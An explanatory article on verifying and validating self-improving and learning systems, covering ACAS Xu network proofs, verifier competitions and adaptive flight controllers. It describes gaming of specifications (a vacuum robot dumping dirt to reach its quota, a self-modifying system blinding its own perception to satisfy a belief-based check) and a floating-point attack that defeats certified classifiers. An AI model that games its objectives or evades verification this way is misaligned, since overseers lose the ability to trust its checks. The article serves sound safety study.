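# Verification and validation of self-improving general intelligence

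## Verification, validation and what self-improvement changes

Engineers verify and validate a system before they trust it. Verification shows that the system satisfies a stated specification. Validation shows that the system, including its specification, serves its intended purpose. A report of the US National Academies traces the words to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and *valere*, to be worth. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, quoted in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

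Engineers developed verification and validation for software that people write and then leave unchanged until the next release. A self-improving system changes its own parameters, code or learning method, or builds its successor, so as to perform better. Whoever checked one version then has to explain how far the results apply to later versions. Generality adds another difficulty. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that users of a generally intelligent system will have reasons to employ it in more and more environments. This makes it hard to write a valid requirements specification, and equally hard to design a valid sandbox test, which is a trial run in an isolated setting.

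### The form of a verification theorem

Verification compares two descriptions. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, treat "specification" and "implementation" as roles. A detailed design is the implementation when engineers check it against the overall design, and the specification when they check source code against it. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people actually need. Pezzè and Young hold that this necessarily involves human judgement, and therefore possible misunderstanding and disagreement.

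*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) applied the distinction to AI. It uses "verification" for proving that a system has certain formal properties, and "validity" for the problem of ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that Russell and Tegmark helped to plan, uses "validation" where the earlier paper uses "validity", and keeps "validity" for how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. It also defines verification more loosely, allowing qualitative justifications as well as guarantees.

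A verification theorem, as Russell and colleagues set it out, has this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is the environment assumption and ψ the requirement, both stated precisely enough to use in a mathematical proof. For a lift, φ might state that the cable holds and the door sensor works, and ψ that the car never moves with its doors open. The advantage of proof over testing is that the theorem covers every environment where φ is true, including those no engineer has tried. It gives no information about environments where φ is false.

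A verified system can therefore still fail in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the world, so that the system violates ψ even though the proof is correct. Or the system may satisfy ψ but produce a result people find highly undesirable, because ψ was not what they wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate a faulty ψ with an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible and which can empty its own container.

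Suppose that a room holds 10 units of dirt and that ψ requires the robot to collect 50. The robot picks up the 10 units, empties them onto the floor and picks them up again, until it has collected them five times and its running total is 50. A verifier who compares the total with ψ will pass the robot. Any robot that passes must dump at least 40 units, because the amount collected cannot exceed the 10 units in the room plus whatever the robot has put back. And since ψ contains no clause about the state of the floor, a robot that empties its container once more after the fifth round also satisfies ψ, and leaves the room as dirty as it was at the start.

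Russell and colleagues would base the requirement on how clean the floor is. Let ψ′ require that at most 1 unit of dirt remain on the floor when the robot stops. One pass is then enough to satisfy ψ′, and the robot gains nothing by dumping dirt.

It can be hard to say which of the two failures has occurred. Suppose the designers chose the figure of 50 with large, filthy halls in mind, and φ stated that every room holds at least 50 units. The robot can satisfy ψ in such a hall by ordinary cleaning, but in the room with 10 units φ is false, and the robot can satisfy ψ only by dumping. Russell and colleagues allow for this case, in which satisfying ψ has bad results only because φ does not hold. An investigator could blame either φ or ψ, and the proof would be correct in both cases.

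### Why nobody can verify the specification

Most people would agree that ψ′ improves on ψ, but they cannot prove it. A proof would need a second formal description to compare ψ′ with, and Russell and colleagues observe that nobody has separately formalised "beneficial" or "desirable". If somebody did, and called the result ψ\*, a mathematician could perhaps prove that any behaviour satisfying ψ′ also satisfies ψ\*. It would still be unclear whether ψ\* describes what people want, and a third formula would raise the same question. A robot that pushes all the dirt into the corridor satisfies ψ′, so a person has to look at the result and judge it unacceptable.

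Analysts can find some flaws in a specification before that point. Pezzè and Young note that it can be inconsistent, because it requires two properties that cannot both be true, or ambiguous. The original ψ would pass both checks, because it is precise and free of contradiction, and a robot can satisfy it. MIRI lists methods of "formal validation" as worth pursuing, to raise confidence that verifiers are proving the right properties. It adds that even a formal proof about such a system amounts to strong probabilistic evidence, because the assumptions behind it are uncertain. Russell and colleagues report a common observation from software verification, that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

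### Sound and complete checks

With the right specification in hand, verifiers meet another limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Pezzè and Young explain that almost every interesting property of program behaviour embeds this problem: an infallible automatic check for the property would also solve the halting problem, so no such check exists. This does not mean that verification always fails, only that each technique fails on at least one program. (In practice, they add, failure is common.)

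Exhaustive testing is no way out. Pezzè and Young consider a function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. (The book's own figure of 30,000 years rests on an arithmetical slip; the point stands.)

Verifiers can choose whether a check errs by accepting faulty programs or by rejecting correct ones. A check is *sound* if it accepts only programs that have the property in question, and *complete* if it accepts every program that has it. Testing is unsound, since a faulty program can pass any finite set of tests. A conservative analysis is sound but incomplete. It never accepts a faulty program, but it may raise so many false alarms that people cannot pick out the real faults. Verifiers can also check a simpler property that implies the one they care about. Java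 does this when it rejects any program in which some path through the code leaves a variable without a starting value, even if no execution could follow that path. The substitution is safe only because the simpler property implies the original one. A benchmark score is also easy to check, but it does not imply the property verifiers care about.

In research on self-improvement, a *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. A sound gate never accepts a bad change, and a complete gate never rejects a good one. Papers differ on what makes a change bad. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) counts a change as bad if it brings no improvement, and its definition of completeness also requires that the gate never miss an available improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines a gate as sound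 if everything it accepts is safe, so a sound gate could still accept changes that make the system worse at its job. A gate that rejects everything would also be sound, so the paper also requires the gate to keep accepting improvements indefinitely.

### What learning changes

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, shows how far verification can go when conditions are favourable. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But Russell and colleagues point out that the correctness of traditional software is defined relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on. The designers of a robot or a self-driving car know only part of the environment it will operate in, which is one reason they let it learn.

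Once the system learns, verifiers still have to show that its software correctly implements the intended learning algorithm. But the system may also act on a *world model*, a learned description of how the environment responds to its actions. If that model is wrong, the behaviour can violate ψ even though the learning code is correct. The designers cannot inspect the model in advance, because it does not exist until the system has learned from data.

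Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for this situation, called ε–δ or "probably approximately correct" bounds. Under such a bound, the learned rule errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. A simpler, related bound shows roughly how many test cases a finished system needs. If the system's true failure rate is ε or higher, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which drops below δ once n reaches roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. With δ at 0.01, it takes about 4,600 cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 4.6 million to rule out one in a million. Bounds on the learning process generally need more cases, because they must hold for every rule the learner might have picked. Russell and colleagues judge the required sample sizes to be prohibitively large even in the simple settings where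 the theory works.

Those settings are a strong assumption. The bounds mostly require data that are independent and identically distributed, so the cases met in use must come from the same source, with the same frequencies, as the cases seen in training. This assumption belongs in φ and, like the rest of φ, can be false. It is especially doubtful for a self-improving system, whose actions may alter the data it meets later. The 4,600 clean cases are also evidence only about the version that ran them. After a modification, the testers must restart the count unless somebody can show that the modification doesn't affect the property.

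### Checking decisions against beliefs

If nobody can model the real environment accurately, verifiers can try to leave it out. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) proposed verifying only the choices a system makes given its beliefs. Russell and colleagues cite this as a practical approach when designers know the environment only in part. It suits systems that separate the control software for sensors and motors from a decision program, which stores explicit beliefs such as "the robot is in square (0,1)". Safety verification ordinarily tries to prove □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, which means that the program always believes that nothing bad is happening.

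Their simplest example is a robot that searches a grid for a person buried in rubble. They used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible execution of a program. Each time the robot requested a reading, its sensor could either report a human or not. On a three-by-three grid, they verified two properties. First, if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. Second, if it never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

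Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions to get from these beliefs to a proof that the robot eventually finds the human. They assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it shares a square with one, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the human might never occupy the same square at the same time.

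So φ returns, this time as an explicit assumption. Dennis and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model of the whole environment tends to bury such assumptions in its code, where even the modellers may overlook them. They also acknowledge that the guarantees cover only the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. Their own program, for example, records the belief that the robot is in the next square before it issues the command to move there. If a wheel jammed, the robot would stay in the first square but come to believe that it had visited all nine, and both verified properties would still hold.

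The approach looks even weaker for self-improving systems. The checker could read the rescue robot's beliefs because programmers had written them as symbols, but a trained neural network has no such symbols to read. A system that can alter its own perception code might also satisfy □B¬bad by losing the ability to detect anything bad. Guaranteed Safe AI, a later research programme, instead calls for proofs against an explicit model of the world.

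### Four degrees of change

How much of a verification result still holds depends on what changes after verification. The mildest case is a system that learns during training and is then frozen. Its parameters are harder to read than source code but no more changeable. Until somebody retrains the system, a theorem about its parameters stays true, and only the environment can drift away from φ.

Other systems keep learning while in use. Their learning code stays the same, but their parameters change with experience, so verifiers must either prove something about every parameter setting the code could reach or repeat their checks as the parameters change. The assumption φ must also cover the incoming data, because the data determine how the system changes.

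A system that rewrites its code can change its learning method, and possibly the procedure that approves changes. MIRI suggests that some parts need more protection than others. Occasional errors in a rewritten speech synthesiser may be acceptable, but the core decision-making algorithms, including the module that approves self-modifications, need strong assurance.

Finally, a system may build a successor that need not share any of its code. Verifiers then have to examine the new system from scratch or rely on the builder's assessment. Russell and colleagues warn that Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious way for one formal reasoner to verify another of similar strength. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading developers already use AI increasingly to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and human operators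 may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a compact notation for how verification changes when a system can modify itself. Let x₀ be the initial system and T a computable rule that turns each version into the next, so that x₁ = T(x₀), x₂ = T(x₁) and so on. A static guarantee states that x₀ has some property P. A dynamic guarantee states that every version in the sequence has it. The natural way to prove the dynamic guarantee is by induction, which requires a proof that x₀ has P and a proof that T never turns a version with P into one without it. For a system that cannot change, the first proof is enough. If verifiers replace the second proof with a check that is reliable but not certain, the risk of error accumulates with each change. For example, if each accepted change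 has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying P, the probability that P survives 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

To compare claims of assurance across such different systems, a reader needs to know what the verifiers checked, which specification they checked it against, what they assumed, and who judged whether the system served its purpose. For the rescue robot, Dennis and colleagues checked the decision program against a handful of logical formulas. To conclude from those checks that the robot would achieve a rescue, they had to assume working sensors, working motors and a human who does not move. Nobody judged whether the robot served its purpose, since the researchers had written the code to illustrate their method.

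## Proving properties of a trained neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype neural networks have become one of the most popular test cases for methods that prove properties of a trained network. The networks had finished learning before anyone tried to verify them.

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and chooses one of five advisories for its own aircraft, the ownship: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table that the system originally used instead of a neural network. The table gives each advisory a score in each of 120 million situations. Seven quantities define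 a situation: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, even though the designers had already thinned it by a factor of 180.

Julian and colleagues trained a network to approximate the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold. They penalised errors more heavily when they could change which advisory scored best. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advisories in one comparison, against 72 to 74 per cent with an ordinary penalty. The network still did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters, because it smoothed out errors from rounding each situation to the nearest table entry.

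To speed up the calculation, developers replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs, 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Earlier evaluators had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations could not prove that such properties held.

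### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive, and outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, and outputs 0. It is linear in both states, so the network is piecewise linear.

A verifier takes a region of inputs as φ and a requirement on the outputs as ψ. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the requirement. If the search covers every possibility and finds none, the property holds.

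Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The fastest check computes a range for each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5, because the calculation does not account for both units receiving the same x. Reaching y = 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and 1 or less in the second.

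Splitting at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, recovers this information:

- For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 1.
- For x between 1 and 2, the second unit outputs x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, and the requirement holds. The first unit needed no split because x is never negative in this region.

Each unit that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Each combination is an ordinary linear problem, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, usually solves quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations, but many of them are impossible. If x in the example could also be negative, both units would be undecided, giving four combinations. The one with the first unit inactive and the second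 active is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1.

Katz and colleagues proved that no verifier is likely to escape the difficulty altogether. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they translated a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to set yes/no variables so that every one of a list of clauses is true, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for a true condition and 0 for a false one, then

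1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. This takes one ReLU for each clause. The network adds up the results, and the question becomes whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT and on every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

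NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Reluplex does much better on the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method by letting a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input implies, then repairing the mismatch. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times, and it tightens the bounds on the units' values as it runs. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

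### Ten properties and two violations

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on many. The completed runs took about 244 hours of computing in total.

| Property, in words | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays under a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
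| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
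| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder after "strong left": clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The two violations led to opposite decisions. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but reviewers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so they dropped the requirement and kept the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may score another turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed because the network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would correct it.

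Reluplex could find inputs for which the network violated a property, but people had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. They could not rely on agreement with the table to decide, because Julian and colleagues had found that a network could perform better than the table it was trained to imitate. After retraining the network, the verifiers would also have to verify it again unless they could bound how much its outputs had changed.

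Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. At three of five chosen points, no change up to the largest size they tried altered it. At the other two, Reluplex found a change of moderate size that did. They could prove a version of this robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the proof compares two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units.

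### From single advisories to avoided collisions

The properties are narrower than their short descriptions in the table suggest. The formal version of Property 6 covers only one of the 45 networks and excludes intruders within 40 degrees of straight ahead, although its description appears to cover any intruder that is far enough away. The formal version also restricts the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's, to a range of 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees), so that the two aircraft fly in almost exactly opposite directions. Reluplex needed 50 hours for this restricted version.

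Property 3 has a different limitation. It covers cases where the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet a second. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network will advise a turn, but too late to prevent a near-collision. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on the advisories given in the preceding minute and on how the ownship responded to them.

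In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked this larger system, in which the networks run in a loop with the moving aircraft. They required that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. They assumed favorable conditions: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

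Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on the ones they needed instead of splitting ReLUs. Starting from the near-collisions, they worked backwards a second at a time to see whether any chain of advisories led there from a safe distance. They usually found one in less than a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, without the rounding, the near-collisions still happened. In one case the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

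Bak and Tran's method could also prove safety under narrower conditions. It took about 32 minutes to prove that the rounded system has no near-collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. At 964 feet a second, they found a near-collision in the original system. They caution that the safety proof for the rounded system does not carry over to the original networks.

Simulation under the same assumptions was much less effective. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, most batches produced none.

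The networks were an early prototype of a possible replacement for ACAS Xu's table, so these results don't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. But they do show that the properties Katz and colleagues proved imply little about collisions. Katz and colleagues knew this, and suggested combining their technique with methods that model the aircraft's motion.

### Rounding errors

Reluplex treats a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but the network rounds when it runs. Reluplex also rounds, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and restored their equations when it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this raises confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is sound.

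*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can defeat such a guarantee in practice. Jia and Rinard studied image classifiers using MIPVerify, a verifier that is meant to prove that no small change to an image will alter its classification. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the permitted variant closest to misclassification, and added tiny random changes to that variant. In 82 of 320 trials, the classification changed even though MIPVerify had certified that it could not.

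The attack's success depended on the software that ran the classifier. With the same parameters and the same 32 colour images, the attack succeeded 25 times with a fast but less precise method of calculation and 6 times with another. A theorem about the parameters therefore needs an assumption about the program and chip that will use them. Darkening the images made the attack somewhat artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images.

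Jia and Rinard recommend verifiers that track the worst possible rounding error, or networks that use only coarse values, so that rounding cannot affect the result. They reject the simpler remedy of verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, because nobody knows in general how large the margin must be. Rounding looks like the lesser problem for ACAS Xu, since the encounters that Bak and Tran found do not depend on rounding error, whereas Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs on the very edge of what the verifier would certify.

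### The scale of verification in 2025 and 2026

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems, which still included the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. It computes bounds quickly on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

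The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But parameter count can be a poor measure of how hard a property is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, and most units can stay in one state across a region that small, so fewer units need to be split into cases.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately built small image transformers for one set of problems, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The model most similar to a language model was a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. No problem in the competition involved a model that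 writes text. By comparison, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

To reflect the risk of false proofs, the scoring rules award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the property. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, none of them loses points. One team has added a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

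### Why intent has no formula

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. Katz and colleagues could write their properties as inequalities because every input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity. "The intruder is far away" becomes an inequality about distance, and each output stands for one of five known manoeuvres. The input to a language model is a string of text, and no known set of inequalities picks out a category such as all requests for help with a crime. A developer could train a second network to recognise such requests and make it part of the property. The verifier would then prove that the model agrees with the second network, which can misjudge what people mean.

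Much of the field avoids having to define the right answer for every input by proving robustness, which requires only that small changes to the input leave the answer the same. But a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, so robustness is useful only for an input where a person already knows that the model's answer is right. For a general model, people would have to judge answers one at a time, and they would often disagree.

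Even for ACAS Xu, the requirement that aircraft stay 500 feet apart covers only part of the system's purpose. A system that ordered constant, violent turns might meet it, but no operator would want to fly with that system. The designers of the original table therefore weighed collisions against disruptive alerts. They set the relative weight by their own judgement, and none of the proofs about the networks shows whether they chose it well.

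## Systems that change after approval: adaptive flight control and medical software

The ACAS Xu networks stayed the same after training, but engineers have also flown controllers that adjust themselves in the air. An aircraft with such a controller, the rocket-powered X-15-3, broke up over California on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

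### The X-15's adaptive controller

A flight controller's *gain* sets how far it moves the control surfaces to correct a given error. In the thin air at high altitude, the surfaces have little effect, so the gain must be high. In dense air, the same gain makes the controller over-correct, and the aircraft oscillates. A controller can measure the surrounding air and adjust the gain to match, but the Honeywell MH-96 on the X-15-3 didn't use these measurements. It raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly at a characteristic frequency, a sign that instability was near, and lowered the gain when the trembling passed a preset level.

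According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller had met every requirement of its performance specification by the end of its seven acceptance flights. Pilots then used it on 58 more. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered it superior to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s.

The method assumes that the trembling appears whenever the gain is too high, and only then. But electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements could produce similar signals, which lowered the gain at the wrong moment. Slack in the mechanical linkage could also hide the trembling, so that the gain stayed at its maximum during re-entry while the air thickened.

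A large command from the pilot could also saturate the electronics and mask the signal. On two flights, the gain then rose until the controls oscillated at their maximum speed. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and NASA found that the pitch movements had used all the available control, briefly leaving the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

### What investigators blamed for the accident

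About a minute into Adams's flight, a motor in one of the experiments began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams did not notice the aircraft drifting off its heading, and ground controllers had no heading display. The aircraft reached 266,000 feet, turned sideways and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, he still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing.

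The MH-96 then began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and its gain did not fall as the air thickened. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, according to the timeline Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

The accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and the break-up on the adaptive controller. Its two major recommendations were a heading display for the control room and vertigo tests for pilots. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the experimental equipment, which managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions, and on ground controllers who did not abort the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. They agree with the board that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and conclude that Adams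 could probably have prevented them by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which he apparently forgot to do.

The controller had passed its acceptance tests, and engineers knew it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. The tests showed that it met the specification on the test flights, but they could not show how it would behave after a high-altitude spin.

### Neural networks on an F-15

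In the 2000s NASA tested a more ambitious design, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network compared the aircraft's response with the one the designers wanted and adjusted the controls to reduce the difference. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that the network first learned in real time during flights in 2006. The network was tiny by current standards, with seven weights for the pitch correction in a diagram by Bosworth, a NASA engineer. His slides list two safeguards on learning: the weights did not change when errors were below a threshold, and no weight could exceed a fixed limit.

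The engineers simulated two kinds of failure in software, without disabling any part of the aircraft. In the first, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how strongly the canards, small wings near the nose, responded to its angle to the airflow. In the second, they froze one stabilator, a moving surface on the tail. Pilots flew in formation and tracked other aircraft, with the learning on and off, and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, a standard ten-point rating for test pilots. The project's target was to improve flying qualities by one level, where each level covers several points on the scale.

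Learning improved the stability margins in the first case. The frozen stabilator was a harder test. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) examines it in formation flight. NASA engineers who later analysed the networks found little or no benefit from learning when a control surface failed. They also found a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. Their redesigned controller performed significantly better in flight.

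So the pilots judged whether the system served its purpose, and the engineers went back to the design because of what the pilots found. The evidence covers only failures that the engineers chose and could fly safely. In *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, Burken and Larson (2009) list a limit of half a g on sudden sideways accelerations as one of the constraints. The accelerations of a damaged aircraft would not be confined to that limit.

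### Proving that errors stay bounded

Engineers can supplement test flights with a proof of stability. They usually use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be. If they can show that this quantity never increases, the errors will stay within a bound set by its starting value.

Reduce the aircraft to one number x, its rate of roll, and write ẋ for the speed at which x changes. Suppose that

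ẋ = ax + u,

where u is the control input and a is a constant that nobody knows. The designers want the aircraft to follow a reference model, ẋₘ = −xₘ + r, where r is the pilot's command. They use the controller u = r − θx and let it learn θ. If θ equalled a + 1, the aircraft would behave exactly like the model.

Let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error and d = θ − (a + 1) the error in the learned number. Substituting the controller into the equation for the aircraft gives

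ė = −e − dx.

Now choose the learning rule θ̇ = ex, and the Lyapunov function V = (e² + d²)/2. Its rate of change is

V̇ = eė + dḋ = (−e² − edx) + dex = −e².

The designers chose that learning rule because it makes the two terms containing d cancel, so V can never rise. If the aircraft starts with e = 0 and d = 2, then V starts at 2, and e always stays between −2 and 2. The proof doesn't require a value for a, but it also doesn't show that the controller learns a, because V̇ contains no term that forces d towards zero. A bound of 2 might also be far too loose for a pilot.

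The proof assumes that a stays constant, that the sensor measures x exactly, and that u can be as large as the controller requires. If damage changes a, d jumps, which raises V, and the bound must be recomputed from the higher value.

The limit on u is more serious. If a = 1 and u must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can recover once x exceeds 1, because ẋ is then positive for every allowed u. The two roll incidents on the X-15 involved a limit of this kind.

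*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) presents a replacement for the MH-96 that accounts for the limits of the aircraft's control surfaces. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from surfaces that have reached their limit and adapts only to the rest. Its proof assumes that the limits are known and uses linear approximations of the aircraft's motion around chosen flight conditions. The paper models damage as a loss of control effectiveness. In a simulation where the right tail surface suddenly lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness, the MH-96 lost control and the new controller completed the flight.

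Dydek and colleagues conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, which goes well beyond what their simulation showed. They had no flight recordings from the accident, so the 80 per cent loss is their conjecture about the effect of the electrical fault. Their model also reproduced neither the excessive wing-rocking nor Adams's recovery from the spin.

Other proofs make different assumptions. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show that their controller keeps errors bounded if the commands change slowly enough, but a pilot in an emergency may change them faster. Ashish Tiwari of SRI International automated part of the search for suitable assumptions. He wrote both the assumption and the guarantee as formulas with some numbers left blank, and used a solver to look for values that make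 the guarantee hold in every state the assumption allows. An engineer still has to judge whether a real aircraft satisfies the resulting assumption.

### Measuring the network's uncertainty in flight

If the assumptions might fail, engineers can monitor the system for problems while it runs. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues included a Bayesian monitor in their approach to checking the F-15's controller. Such a monitor treats each of the network's weights as uncertain, narrows that uncertainty as data arrive, and calculates how uncertain the network's output is.

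For example, a network might have one weight w and output wb, where b is its input. If w has an initial variance of 1 and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 1, four measurements at b = 1 reduce the variance of w to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The variance of the output is b² times that, or 0.2 at b = 1 and 1.8 at b = 3. The monitor gives a wider margin of error in conditions unlike those already measured, and engineers can set a limit on that margin, beyond which the learned correction is disregarded.

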